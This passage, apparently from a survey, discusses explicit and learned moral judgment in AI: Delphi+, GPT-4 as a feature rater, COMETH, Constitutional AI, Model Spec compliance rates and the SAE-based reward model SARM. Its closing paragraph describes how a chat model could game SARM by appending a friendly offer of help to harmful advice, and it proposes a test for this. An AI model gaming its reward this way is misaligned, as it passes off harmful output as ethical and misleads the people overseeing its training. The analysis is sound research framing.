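Delphi+ keeps Delphi's design and adds training data. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, about 59,000 of which concerned gender, race or another social identity. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Errors on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% of prompts to 0.7% (about 105 to 57). When the prompts said that people "should have" each right, errors fell from 0.2% to 0.1%.

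Jiang and colleagues describe this as an approximation of a top-down measure, because people chose the data to fill known gaps. But the finished system has no part that people can read, so the designers' choices affect its verdicts only through what it learned. The method also works only for gaps that somebody has noticed. The human-rights test covers much the same subject as the new data, so it doesn't show whether Delphi+ improved on other subjects.

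### When a language model does the rating

MedEthEx and GenEth depend on people to rate each case, but a language model can now rate the cases instead. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tried several ways to divide the work. They tested how well each method predicted people's judgments of 148 stories about breaking a rule, such as cutting in line or damaging a neighbor's property.

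| Who names the features | Who rates them | What combines them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Fitted weights | 83.3% |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | Fitted weights | 84.1% |
| Psychologists | GPT-4 | The psychologists' own models, where they existed | 84.1% |
| Psychologists | People | The psychologists' own models | 88.1% |
| Nobody | Nobody | GPT-4 judges the story directly | 84.3% |

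With GPT-4 as the rater, the explicit rules were no more accurate than GPT-4 by itself. But they predicted the share of people who would find an act acceptable much better, with an average error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 29 for GPT-4 alone. Part of that advantage comes from fitting weights to people's judgments, since GPT-4 judged the stories directly without such fitting.

One of the psychologists' models covers stories in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbor's house:

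**P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β × cost)))**

Here "offer" is what the stranger pays, "cost" is the price of undoing the damage, β sets how much each dollar of damage counts against a dollar of payment, and γ sets how sharply opinion shifts. Suppose the offer is $1,000 and β is 2. If the rater puts the repairs at $400, the difference is 1,000 − 2 × 400 = +200, and the model predicts that most people would accept the act. If the rater puts them at $600, the difference is −200 and the prediction reverses. Every part of the formula is readable, but the prediction still depends on the rater's estimate of the repairs, which the formula provides no way to check.

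Using people's ratings instead of GPT-4's raised accuracy in predicting people's verdicts by four points, even though GPT-4's estimates of repair costs were close to the true costs and people often guessed too high. People presumably judge Hank by their own inflated estimates, so more accurate ratings can predict their verdicts less well. A designer has to decide whether the ratings should be correct or should match what people believe.

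### Features that a model names and marks

*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the features as well. Its system, COMETH, learns from the judgments of 101 people, who each rated some of 300 short scenarios as blame, support or neutral. The scenarios cover six kinds of act, including stealing and euthanasia. For each kind, a program groups the scenarios that drew similar judgments, and a language model lists what those in each group have in common, such as "food for family". The model then marks each feature as present or absent in every scenario. A rule with fitted weights uses these marks to assign a new scenario to a group, and the group's most common judgment is the verdict.

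Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for asking the language models directly. They appear to have counted every answer in the wrong format as a mistake when calculating the second figure. Qwen3-Next-80B, which always used the right format, matched the majority about 45% of the time when asked directly and 59% of the time as part of COMETH. That is still a clear improvement, though only COMETH had people's judgments of similar scenarios to learn from.

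The marks are often doubtful. In one scenario, a father steals food to feed his starving children. The model marked eight features as present, but only "food for family" and "urgent need" clearly fit. It also marked "from neighbors", "from warehouses" and "during disaster", none of which is in the scenario. Morlat and colleagues still describe the marks as consistent with what a person would choose.

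If the model makes mistakes like these regularly, the fitted weights can adjust to them, so the verdicts may not get much worse. But "from warehouses" then means whatever the model tends to mark that way, and anyone who takes the label literally will misread the weight next to it. The rule's explanation of a verdict may therefore be wrong, even though the rule does decide the verdict.

There is some evidence that language models find moral features fairly consistently. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models identify largely the same features after researchers make morally irrelevant changes to a case. This is encouraging for the rating step, but the test assumes that models find the right features in the original cases. A model could also identify a feature every time and still rate it too high.

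### Does an explicit rule match the model's own verdict?

Adding up ratings, even good ones, may give a different verdict from the one the model would reach by itself. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had models judge single acts and then people described by two acts. It scored both with Elo ratings, which are calculated from many comparisons, as in chess. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how models rated the people.

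The rest was partly systematic. When the sums were nearly equal, the more extreme act had extra influence, worth 35 Elo points on average. On the usual Elo scale, a 35-point lead raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 55%. All ten frontier models in the study showed this pattern, so a program that only added up their ratings would sometimes override their judgments. That may be an improvement, but the designer needs a reason to think adding is the better rule.

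Language models can also rate advice after another model has given it. In *MedConstBench* (2026), a panel of models scores answers about medical ethics from 0 to 2 on each of twelve criteria, and a fixed formula averages the scores. These scores play no part in producing the answers. One criterion is whether the answer considers the fair distribution of resources. An answer could get full marks for discussing fairness even if fairness had no effect on its recommendation.

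### Training on written principles

Developers of chat models also specify some moral features in words and leave most of the rest to training. *Deep Value Benchmark* compares the common goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless with Ross's duties of beneficence, fidelity and non-maleficence. Like Ross's duties, these goals can conflict.

In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model uses a document of principles, the constitution, to critique and revise its own answers during training (Fortune, 2026). It also uses the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic can use the results to train later versions.

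In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. The previous one listed separate principles, while the new one also explains the reasons for them. Anthropic thinks a model needs to understand these reasons to use good judgment in situations nobody planned for.

In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany describes the constitution as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. For example, "drive safely" is a standard, while "drive below 30 miles per hour" is a rule. A standard can apply to situations its writer never imagined, but whoever applies it has to decide what it requires. GenEth's minimum differentials are rules in this sense, while a principle such as "avoid harm" is a standard.

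Written principles leave most of the decision to the model. Suppose it has to rank two answers about the patient with tuberculosis who refuses treatment, and one of the principles is to avoid harm. People chose the word "harm", but the model has to use what it has already learned to judge which answer is more harmful. If it misses the danger to other people, it may rank the wrong answer higher, and training on that ranking could strengthen the mistake. A longer explanation of harm would help, but the model would have to interpret that too.

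Developers can also write rules for settling some conflicts. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes its Model Spec (a document on how models should behave) and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It wants them to follow this order even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. This is a hand-specified combination rule, at least for conflicts between instructions, but the model still has to learn to apply it.

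OpenAI has measured how often its models' answers comply with the Model Spec:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

OpenAI expected some increase because the document changed after it trained the older models, but it also credits real improvements in alignment. The results suggest that written principles can shape behavior quite reliably. They don't show that a model represents a principle the way its writers meant it, because an answer can comply for other reasons. Asking the model which principle it followed doesn't settle this, since its stated reasons may not match its choices. Nobody could predict every answer from the document alone either, because 13% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers in the test did not comply.

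### Reward models built on SAE features

Preference training usually uses a reward model that turns a hidden state into one score, with no indication of what the score rewards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025; published in the AAAI 2026 proceedings) introduces SARM, a system that makes the score depend on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead.

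They start by training an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, using only the state at the end of each sentence. They then discard the later layers and calculate the score directly from the SAE features:

**score = Σ zᵢwᵢ**

Here zᵢ is how active feature i is and wᵢ is its weight. SARM learns the weights from preference data, as an ordinary reward model does. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 SAE features, and at most 192 of them are active for any answer.

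After training, GPT-4o read the texts that activated each feature and described what they had in common. The table shows four of these descriptions.

| GPT-4o's description | Weight | A text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 | A remark on why reusable code is easier to maintain |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | An offer to answer further questions |
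| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | A joke in which a bartender insults his customers |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | A description of services that steal credit card details |

To trace a score, a researcher multiplies each feature's activity by its weight and looks for the largest results. If the features for ethical considerations and harmful advice both had an activity of 100, they would contribute about +0.07 and −0.09 to the score. The researcher can change what SARM rewards by changing a weight.

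Zhang and colleagues tested this by picking the SAE feature that best separated good answers from bad ones on safety questions and multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores on safety questions rose, while scores on unrelated questions hardly changed. A reward model's preference depends on the difference between two answers' scores, so raising both may not change which answer ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many preferences changed.

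Making the score readable did not make SARM less accurate overall. On RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on areas including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, the largest version scored 73.6. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and a conventional reward model based on the same size of Llama scored 71.8. The conventional model did better on safety, scoring 94.2 against SARM's 91.3. Replacing the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size lowered SARM's overall score to 68.4, so the SAE's training helps SARM predict preferences. These scores don't measure whether GPT-4o described the SAE's features correctly.

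The SAE features alone determine the score, but it is much less certain what they mean. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some have unclear meanings, and GPT-4o could describe only those that were active often enough in the texts it saw. Reward training also changes the layers below the SAE, so the same feature may respond to different text afterward. GPT-4o described the features after this training, but further training could make its descriptions out of date.

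One of the texts that activate SARM's feature for "ethical considerations" is a polite way to end an answer. SARM reads the hidden state only at the last token, where such phrases usually appear. Liga and colleagues found that SAE features that looked moral mostly responded to the particular word at which the team measured them. These features were half as active when the prompt ended in "socially" instead of "morally", and nearly inactive when "Morally speaking" came at the start of the sentence. If SARM's feature works the same way, a chat model could raise its score by ending harmful advice with a friendly offer of more help. Researchers could check this by adding the same closing sentence to ethical and unethical answers and comparing how active the feature is.
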